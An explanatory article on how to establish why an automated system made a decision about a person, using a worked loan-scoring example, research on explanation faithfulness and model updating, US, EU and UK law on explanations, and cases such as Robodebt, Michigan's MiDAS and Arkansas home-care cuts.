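# Checking why an automated system decided as it did, including systems that keep learning in use

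## What there is to check in an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that a human makes while relying mainly on the system's output. Banks use such systems to accept or refuse borrowers, employers to sort job applicants, and public authorities to award benefits or to choose whom to investigate. Some of these decisions involve no human at all. The American lending platform Upstart (2026) says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated. In Britain, 75% of financial firms were using AI somewhere in their business by late 2024, and about a third of those uses relied on systems from outside suppliers, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

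A person whom an automated system turns down often has a legal right to know why, and courts and regulators may want to know too. They want the basis of the decision, meaning the data, rules and learned patterns that actually produced the outcome. This can be hard to recover. A model may consist of millions of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, the reasons on a refusal letter may come from a different program or an employee's guess, and the operator may have changed the system by the time anyone looks. Court records, mathematical proofs, tests of models, experiments with people, audits and logs are all relevant, but they establish different things, and some of their findings stop applying when the system changes.

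### A loan application, stage by stage

Suppose a lender scores each applicant and approves those who score 50 or more. The two items on file that matter in this example are an unpaid debt and less than a year at the current address.

| On the applicant's file | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 80 | Approval |
| Under a year at the current address | 70 | Approval |
| An unpaid debt | 60 | Approval |
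| Both problems | 30 | Refusal |

The applicant used as the example from here on has both problems, scores 30 and is refused credit. Both problems are standard reasons for refusing credit in the United States. The sample notice in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists "length of residence" and delinquent obligations among the reasons a lender can tick.

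The debt alone takes 20 points off a clean score of 80, and the short residence alone takes off 10. Together they take off 50, so 20 points of the loss come from the combination. The application failed only because both problems were present, so clearing up either one would get it approved.

When the lender decides, it cannot observe whether the applicant would repay. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out the steps formally. In slightly simplified notation, let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The lender measures features *x*, such as debts and length of residence, and people with those features repay with some true probability *p(x)*. The lender also picks a threshold *t*, according to how much risk of a wrong decision it will accept. The features warrant approval if *p(x)* clears *t*. But the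 lender does not know *p*, and it may not have the right *x* either. It has a model's estimate, *q*, and the features on file, *x′*, so it actually approves if *q(x′)* clears *t*. In the example, the score corresponds to *q* and the threshold is 50.

A refusal can therefore go wrong in several ways. The file may describe the applicant inaccurately. The estimate may be off for people like the applicant. The lender may have set the threshold badly. The features may also leave out something that would change the estimate, and then even a perfect estimate from those features can misjudge the applicant.

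A model can work as designed and still produce a wrong score if the applicant's file is wrong. In March 2022 the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that supplied facts to its scoring models, and for about three weeks the server calculated some date-based facts from a fixed date instead of the current one. The scoring formulas were sound, but by Equifax's own analysis, which the CFPB (2025) cites in its consent order against the company, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low. Length of residence is this kind of date-based fact. If it were measured from a date two months out of date, an applicant thirteen months into a tenancy would appear to have lived there for less than a year, and an applicant who also had a debt on file would fall from 60 to 30. Debt records can be wrong too. A separate coding error in March 2022 duplicated disputed debts in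 46,400 files, and Equifax's matching rules allowed a debt it had deleted after a dispute to reappear when a new collector reported it.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement in place of a lawsuit, gives an unusually full account of the later stages at one lender, the student-loan company Earnest. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million but denies the allegations. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) dates the settlement's announcement to July 10, 2025.

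According to the Attorney General, applications to Earnest went through up to three stages, called "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included knockout rules, which are fixed criteria that reject an applicant outright. Until June 2023, one such rule rejected anyone without at least a green card, with no assessment of their ability to repay. Applicants who passed these stages received a score that affected both approval and interest rate. Until September 2017, the score for refinancing loans included the average default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until 2018, staff could override the model's recommendation, and the company had no practice for recording their reasons. Earnest allegedly designed the model for a later product, at least in part, to replicate decisions on the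 earlier one, which could carry past human judgments into the new model.

The scoring model is only one part of what needs checking. Earnest's green-card rule removed people before they had a risk score, so even a perfect explanation of the score would not have included the rule.

### Computed, accurate, lawful

"Why did the lender refuse me?" combines three questions. One is what the model computed. With both problems on file, the score was 30, below the cutoff of 50. Anyone with the stored inputs and the version of the model that made the decision can confirm the score by running the model again.

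A correct computation can still give an inaccurate result. If the unpaid debt belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant's true score is 70 and the lender should have said yes. If the file is right but the model overstates the risk of people who have both problems, the estimate is wrong, and it takes data on many borrowers to show that. Nobody will find out whether this applicant would have repaid, because the lender never made the loan.

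Whether a decision is lawful is a separate question from how the system computed it and how accurate it is. If short residence mostly picks out recent immigrants, a score that uses it might predict repayment well and still be open to challenge as discrimination, depending on the jurisdiction and the date. The law can change while the computation and its accuracy stay the same. For example, the college-default allegation against Earnest rested on the theory that a neutral-looking input can discriminate through its effects. A vendor's newsletter, Cobalt Intelligence's *Massachusetts Took $2.5M Over AI Underwriting*, reports that federal law dropped that theory on July 21, 2026.

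The person affected can use an answer to seek recourse or to contest the decision, and the two call for different evidence. Recourse means steps toward a better decision next time. Paying the debt would bring the applicant to 70, and waiting out the year at the address would bring them to 60. Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong and seeking its reversal, for instance by proving that the debt is a namesake's. Advice to pay the debt would not help that applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that recourse takes the decision as correct, while contestation presumes that it may not be.

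### Explanations, and whether to believe them

An explanation can cover one decision or a whole model. The table of four scores explains the example lender's whole model because it gives the output for every possible file. A feature attribution could explain the single refusal by giving each input a number for its share in the output. A counterfactual explanation could instead state what change in the person's data would have changed the decision ("with the debt paid, the score would have been 70").

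The example model is designed so that a person can follow it by looking at the table. A traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each item, is also readable. Larger models can't be read this way, so operators turn to post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. Two of the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, show the reader a simple model fitted to imitate the larger one for inputs close to the one being explained, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes them.

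This is why faithfulness matters. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who wrote that an explanation can have either quality without the other and treated faithfulness as a matter of degree. The distinction matters more with language models because they write fluently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious patterns or unsupported evidence.

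In the loan case, "insufficient income" would be a plausible reason for the refusal but an unfaithful one, because the example model does not use income. "Unpaid debt" is harder to judge. Without the debt, the score would be 70 and the loan would be approved, so the decision did depend on the debt. If the debt were the only problem, the score would be 60, which is also an approval, so the debt alone was not enough to cause the refusal. Researchers measure faithfulness in both these ways, among others, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Anyone checking whether a stated reason is faithful therefore has to decide what the reason is supposed to convey.

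In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice giving its main reasons. Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring that those reasons reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. A readable model does not guarantee that they will. Earnest's early refinancing model was a scorecard with weights that people had chosen. Yet according to the Massachusetts Attorney General, staff who declined applicants by hand had to pick reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times left out the educational inputs the models used, so they picked another reason when the true one was missing.

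### Five things that can change afterwards

So far we have assumed that the system being examined is the one that made the decision. A version is the exact set of weights, settings, thresholds and instructions a system had when it made a decision. Four kinds of change can replace one version with another, and they leave different traces.

**Periodic retraining.** The operator retrains the model on newer data, on a schedule or when performance slips, and then releases the new version. Suppose the example lender retrains in April, and the new version gives people with both problems a score of 55, so they are now approved. Anyone who used the current model in May to explain the March refusal would be explaining an approval that never happened. The model does not change between releases, so there are only two versions to tell apart in this case.

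**Learning from live use.** In continual learning, the weights change in response to data the system meets in use, with no separate, finished training phase. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights shift each time a user accepts or rejects a suggestion, so the model in its sixth month is no longer the one evaluators tested. A lender's model that learned this way could change between one applicant and the next. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) notes that most AI systems still stay static after release. Retraining can also become continual learning in effect if it is done in small, constrained steps, as Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) observe in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*.

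**Replacement by a supplier.** Many operators rent a model that another company runs. If the example lender used a rented language model to read applicants' letters and mark debts as unpaid or disputed, a new model behind the same service could read the same letter differently. The model's name may stay the same when the model changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept one model name in service from May 2024 while several successive models ran behind it. Suppliers also withdraw models on their own timetable. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) traced such withdrawals through public code repositories and estimated that 82% of the switches away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Many of these projects are small, and banks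 may be more careful, but hurried, untested swaps are clearly common.

**Stored memory with fixed weights.** A system can keep notes from past work and consult them on new cases. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that adapts only through its memory, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Comparing only the weights would show no change, even though the agent's behaviour can change a good deal. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models irrelevant memories about a user's private habits, such as impatience or thrift, then set them professional tasks. Depending on the model, an average of 38% to 83% of the critical settings moved to worse values, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers had tuned their 105 scenarios to provoke the effect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance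 Initiative points out one advantage of memory for a checker: an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas no one can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

**Drift** differs from all of these because it can happen while the system stays unchanged. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in what the inputs mean. If rents rise and people move more often, more applicants will have short residences, though each may be as good a risk as before. If short residence is no longer associated with missed payments, the model's estimate is now wrong. In either case, the applicant with both problems still scores 30 and an explanation that was faithful last year is still faithful, but the evidence that the score is accurate has weakened. Retraining can restore accuracy while making the old explanation obsolete.

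### Who checks, and what they can see

The person affected has the most at stake but usually has less information than anyone else involved, only the letter and what they put on the form. Freiesleben and colleagues note that people typically know only the features they entered, while lenders also draw on their own databases and public records. Our applicant might not learn that a namesake's debt was on the file.

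An official or employee who reviews the case sees the file and the score, but not necessarily how one led to the other. When Earnest's automated system for generating refusal reasons failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out the reason for the model's decision "without insight as to why", in the Massachusetts Attorney General's words. A reviewer in that position can correct an obvious mistake in the data but can hardly assess the model.

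Courts see what the parties put in evidence or what the judge orders them to disclose, generally long after the event. Regulators can often demand more. The Massachusetts investigators had Earnest's internal chat messages, and the CFPB had Equifax's own analysis of the shifted scores. But regulators still depend on what the company kept. The Earnest settlement requires the company to list its models at least once a year, with the training data, the parameters and the dates when each was in use. The company must also keep the inputs, the model's prediction and how it used the prediction for every application, and it must keep documentation of each algorithmic decision for four years. With those records, someone could identify the version that refused a given applicant and, if the company also kept a working copy, run it again.

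The operator has the widest access, with two large exceptions. First, it may not have kept usable records. The CFPB found that Equifax had to piece together the results of earlier disputes from several systems with limited information. Second, an operator that rents its model from another company may have little more access than its own customers. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, and none published enough for an outside party to verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents.

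## What the law requires a decision-maker to show

What an operator must show a person it has refused depends on who the operator is and where it works. The US Constitution binds public authorities but not private lenders, whose duties come from statutes. European data protection law covers both. Under several of these rules, compliance depends on whether the explanation is faithful, though none uses that word.

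### Public authorities: hearings, equal treatment and reasons

The US Constitution bars the government from depriving a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. A benefit that someone already receives under a statute counts as property. The Supreme Court has never held that a first-time applicant has the same protection, though several lower courts have. Where the protection applies, the government must at least give notice and a chance to be heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court held that the government must give welfare recipients notice detailing its reasons, and a hearing, before stopping their payments.

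How much more an authority owes depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after a state agency reviewed a questionnaire and his medical reports. He could have a full hearing only afterwards, which he argued was too late. The Court told judges to weigh three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, together with the probable value of extra safeguards
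- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost, largely because disability payments, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need and because the decision rested mainly on medical documents.

Much of the argument about an automated system is likely to concern the risk of error. Judges assess that risk over the general run of cases, and the figure depends heavily on which cases are counted. In *Eldridge*, the parties offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed to a hearing. If an agency reports few successful appeals against its software, the software may be accurate, or recipients may be unable to tell from their decision letters that there is anything to appeal.

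Extra safeguards count for more if they would catch more errors. Suppose an agency's system ends someone's housing benefit because of a debt owed by another person with the same name. The recipient can point out the mistake if the agency's letter names the debt, but not if it gives only a score. Disclosing the model's weights would help little here, but could help a great deal if the mistake were in the formula. American courts have applied the test to benefit formulas and staff-rating software, with mixed results.

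Equal protection claims depend on why the authority acted. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C. had failed a written test at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the Constitution and that challengers must prove a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court defined such a purpose as choosing a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

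If a public authority's system takes race as an input and uses it to sort people, challengers don't need separate proof of discriminatory purpose. A neutral-looking input such as length of residence is harder to challenge, because tests of the model can show that it lowers one group's scores but not why somebody included it. To show why, challengers need design documents, internal messages and the history of the rule, which are the kinds of circumstantial evidence the Court listed in *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977). There may be no discriminatory purpose if the model picked up the pattern from its training data and nobody noticed.

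Even after challengers prove a discriminatory purpose, an authority can defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway. A counterfactual test is direct evidence of whether it would have. If the example lender were a public agency, and its officials had added length of residence to the score to keep out people of one national origin, the defence would fail for the applicant with both problems. Without the residence penalty, that applicant scores 60, and the agency would have approved the loan. But the test must use the version that made the decision. The retrained April version gives the same applicant 55 even with the penalty, which wrongly suggests that the penalty made no difference.

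European public bodies must routinely give reasons for their decisions. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights places this duty on the EU's own institutions, and EU courts apply it to national authorities acting under EU law. The reasons must be full enough for the person affected to decide whether to challenge the decision and for a court to review it. National law can go further. In France, a person can ask an authority how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, what data it used and where the data came from, which parameters and weights it applied to their case, and what operations it performed. France's Constitutional Council added in 2018 that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

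### Credit refusals in the United States

Much of what private lenders must show is set by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the rules under it, Regulation B. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send an adverse action notice, which must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be the "principal" ones, and failure to reach a qualifying score does not count as a reason.

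The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains what this means for complex models. Under the official interpretations it collects, the stated reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant would not see how the factor, such as "age of automobile", relates to creditworthiness. If the real reason is missing from a sample form, the lender may not tick the nearest one instead, as Earnest's staff allegedly did.

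The CFPB concluded from these rules that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot state accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The bureau added in a footnote that, because post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, the lender must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may not be possible with less interpretable models.

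A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In our example, the lender could list "delinquent obligations" and "length of residence" without mentioning that resolving either problem would have led to approval.

Lenders also have some choice over which reasons count as principal. Under the official interpretations, a lender can report the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either among people who only just passed or among all applicants. Both methods depend on each factor having its own points. In the example model, 20 of the 50 lost points come from the combination of problems, so the lender must decide how to divide those 20 among the factors before using either method.

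A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of credit inquiries. The CFPB pointed out that this disclosure does not satisfy ECOA. The key factors explain the score, and the lender may have refused credit for some other reason.

The circular is no longer official guidance. On May 12, 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) lists the circular among them in its library entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). In the withdrawal notice, CFPB (2025) cited an internal memorandum from the previous month against improper use of guidance. The bureau did not question the content of any of the documents in the notice, according to the NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and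 Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and said it might reinstate some.

The withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official interpretations that the circular quoted, so a lender using a complex model must still give accurate principal reasons. The withdrawal did remove the bureau's formal statement that a model's opacity does not excuse a lender from this duty. NCLC (2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in litigation, where they may persuade a judge but are not binding.

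### When a credit score is itself a decision

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are used.

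Credit bureaus complicated this scheme, because one company computes the score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this split in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit bureau involved. The CJEU's interpretations of EU law bind national courts.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whom to lend to.

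The CJEU rejected that argument. It held that a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the person could be left without an explanation, because the bureau could say that it had made no decision and the lender generally would not have the information to explain the score. SCHUFA-type scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Court treated this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

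Whether a lender draws strongly on a score is a question of fact. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost all loan applicants with low scores, and the CJEU relied on that finding (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Another bureau could dispute that description with figures showing that lenders often approve people with low scores. Records of approvals and refusals at each score level would be better evidence than a contract describing the score as advisory.

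A similar question arises when the same organisation produces the score and employs the reviewer. EU data protection authorities have advised since 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who confirms every refusal within seconds would not meet that standard.

### The €10 phone contract

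In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU had to say what the explanation should contain. A mobile operator in Austria had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the judges found that this did not let her work out how it had arrived at her score.

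That decision was final, but the company supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act on the ground that the company had already done enough. CK then sued the city. The Vienna court hearing her case appointed an expert to say what the company should hand over, and the expert listed four things:

- the personal data used for each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
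- the value assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and the six months after CK's score, so that CK could check the answer.

The information the company had given CK, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the disclosed information was false, and it worried that a right of access would be worthless if a company could meet it with an incorrect account.

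The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The company must provide it even if the calculation is complex.

The Court considered two possible reasons for the mismatch. If the company had failed to give CK the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she was entitled to that profile. If the actual assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result, the company had to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result.

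The CJEU did not accept much of the expert's list in that form. It held that merely communicating a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, and people must understand the reasons to be able to contest them. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Our applicant would then learn that the refusal depended on both the debt and the short residence, and would know to check those entries.

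Such a statement is useful only if it is true of the version that scored the person. The words "actually applied" refer to the original calculation, not to the model a company runs when it answers. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling of October 2019 and the judgment of February 27, 2025. The judgment sets no rule for how long a company must keep a working copy of the original model, so a person may have a right to an explanation that nobody can still produce accurately.

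The CJEU held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the competent data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had ruled out access, as a general rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found such a blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

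This makes it possible to check whether the explanation is faithful, but CK cannot do so alone. The Vienna judges had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for the person to verify that the decision rested on it. The CJEU confirmed her right to check that her data were correct, but it did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that consumers still have no direct right to the weightings. An authority or judge with the protected material could compare the explanation with the calculation if they had the necessary technical help.

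### The dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers had argued for almost a decade over whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) popularised the idea that it did. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which an organisation can do before any decision, from explaining why it reached a particular decision.

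The GDPR mentions an explanation "of the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of the preamble, and recitals do not create binding rights by themselves. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words about "logic involved" as Article 15, but they cover notices that organisations give when they collect or obtain data, usually before there is a decision to explain. Wachter and colleagues therefore read the phrase as covering only how the system works in general. Selbst and Powles (2017) answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

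In its 2025 judgment, the CJEU reached a position close to that of Selbst and Powles. It read Article 15(1)(h) together with the right to contest and recital 71, and found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), an analysis by the law firm CMS, treats the debate over whether such a right exists as settled.

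The ruling concerns decisions within Article 22, so an organisation can still argue that a human made the decision and that it owes no explanation of this kind. CMS also says it is uncertain how much secret material an authority will demand and how it will keep that material safe, and that the answers may differ between countries.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and its starting date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a human makes with a system's help. It applies when a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the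 decision.

Annex III covers systems used in fields such as employment, education and essential services, with exceptions. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's association, confirms that these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will mainly be used where human involvement keeps a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It also requires less information about the model than the GDPR does. A bank could describe how much weight its loan officer gave a score without being able to say how the supplier computed it.

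The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, 2026, has since postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI built into regulated products, the duties now start on August 2, 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission wanted the start to depend on a later finding that standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

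Under the text of the amended Article 113, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. That remains the Act's general starting date, and none of the listed exceptions covers Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The new high-risk dates apply to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III.

Article 86 may still be of little use before December 2027. It depends on a system being high-risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among those postponed. A deployer can therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. A person seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems listed in Annex III, and that legislators postponed other provisions but not this one. The text supports the August 2026 date, but a person can't count on getting an explanation under Article 86 before the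 classification rules start.

Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Operators include deployers. Read literally, this provision would let a lender keep using a scoring system from 2027 without ever owing an Article 86 explanation, as long as the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest. CMS reported in March 2025 that a court had already referred a question on Article 86(1) to the CJEU.

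### Colorado, California and Britain

Colorado passed a statute on high-risk AI in 2024. Under its original text, a company that uses such a system to make an adverse decision about a matter such as a loan, job or home must state the principal reasons, how much and in what way the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person affected can correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and efforts to rewrite the statute continued into 2026. Anyone relying on these duties therefore needs to check which text applied on the date of the decision.

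In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. People can then ask for information about the logic that processed their data, the outcome, and how the business used the output, though the business may withhold trade secrets. The rules do not apply if a person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. They also do not cover much bank lending, because California's privacy statute exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law covers.

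The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction Britain inherited from the EU by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in most cases, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it does not bind them.

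| Right | What the operator must show | To whom | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US due process | Adequate notice and a fair chance to correct errors | The person; a court | The notice, the case file, error rates across cases |
| US equal protection | The same decision without the discriminatory purpose, once challengers prove that purpose | A court | Design records and messages; a rerun of the deciding version without the input |
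| Reasons from European public bodies | Grounds full enough to challenge and review | The person; a court | The case file, the rules applied, the system's part in the decision |
| US credit notices (ECOA) | The specific principal reasons | The applicant; regulators and courts | Stored inputs, the deciding version, a validated method for selecting reasons |
| GDPR Article 22 | Meaningful human involvement, or an exception with safeguards | The data protection authority; a court | Approvals and refusals by score, override records, the contract, consent or statute relied on |
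| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied | The person; an authority or court for protected material | The actual profile, the data used, counterfactual results from the deciding version |
| AI Act Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person | The output, the reviewer's notes, the procedure for using the score |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, data types and sources | The consumer | Decision records, data sources, the appeal file |
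| California privacy rules | The logic, the outcome and the use of the output | The consumer, on request | Processing records, the output, proof of any human analysis |
| UK rules since 2026 | Information about the decision and a working route to challenge it | The person; the regulator | The notice, records of human review, changed outcomes |

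## What court cases and official inquiries have revealed

Courts and official inquiries can make an operator disclose its formula, the data behind it and internal emails, and can make its staff answer questions under oath. The operator would never put this information in a letter to the person affected. In several cases, this evidence showed that the system did not work as the operator had described, or that the operator did not know how well it worked.

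Many of the systems were simple. Some applied rules that people had written by hand, and others used a formula fitted to old data.

| Case | Decision | How the system reached it | What investigators could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Demands to repay welfare | A fixed rule | Legal advice, emails, testimony |
| Michigan unemployment benefits | Findings of fraud | Fixed rules | Tens of thousands of past cases |
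| Arkansas home care | Weekly hours of care | Fixed sorting rules | The algorithm, testimony about the software |
| Idaho disability care | Yearly care budget | A formula fitted to past records | The formula, its data, testimony |
| Houston teachers | Dismissal | A statistical model | District records, some of the code |
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin | Prison sentence | A statistical risk score | The score and its inputs |
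| SyRI, Netherlands | Whom to investigate for fraud | Undisclosed | The legislation, but not the model |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Whose claim to check | A self-learning model | Data, indicators, internal records |
| Uber, Netherlands | Suspending or removing drivers | Automatic triggers | Evidence from a regulator's investigation |

### Errors in simple rules

Australian welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. From 2015 a government debt-recovery scheme, later known as Robodebt, compared those reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If it had no more detailed income data, it divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

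Suppose someone had no earnings and drew benefits for half the year, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the other half. Averaged over the whole year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person would seem to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. People in this position had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

Anyone who knew the rule could have reproduced such a debt. The arithmetic was correct, but the debt was often inaccurate and had no legal basis, because entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight. The government conceded the legal point in a Federal Court case in November 2019. In 2021 the court approved a class-action settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts.

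A Royal Commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It found that the social services department had received internal legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the problem, and testing the software could not have revealed either the advice or the omission.

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Its system, MiDAS, went live in October 2013 and could spread a worker's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, which made honest claims look false. It then sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer in time, the system could find fraud without any employee looking at the case. The worker could then have to repay the disputed benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount.

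After a federal lawsuit, the state's unemployment agency reviewed 22,427 fully automated fraud findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. It reached the same conclusion about 44% of the 31,206 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. But the review is strong evidence about the system's accuracy, because it included people who had never appealed. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

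The problem in Arkansas was partly in the software. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state then had them fill in a long questionnaire, and an algorithm used the answers to sort each person into a group with a set number of hours. Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), in The Verge, describes how Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and how the nurse who assessed her could not tell her why.

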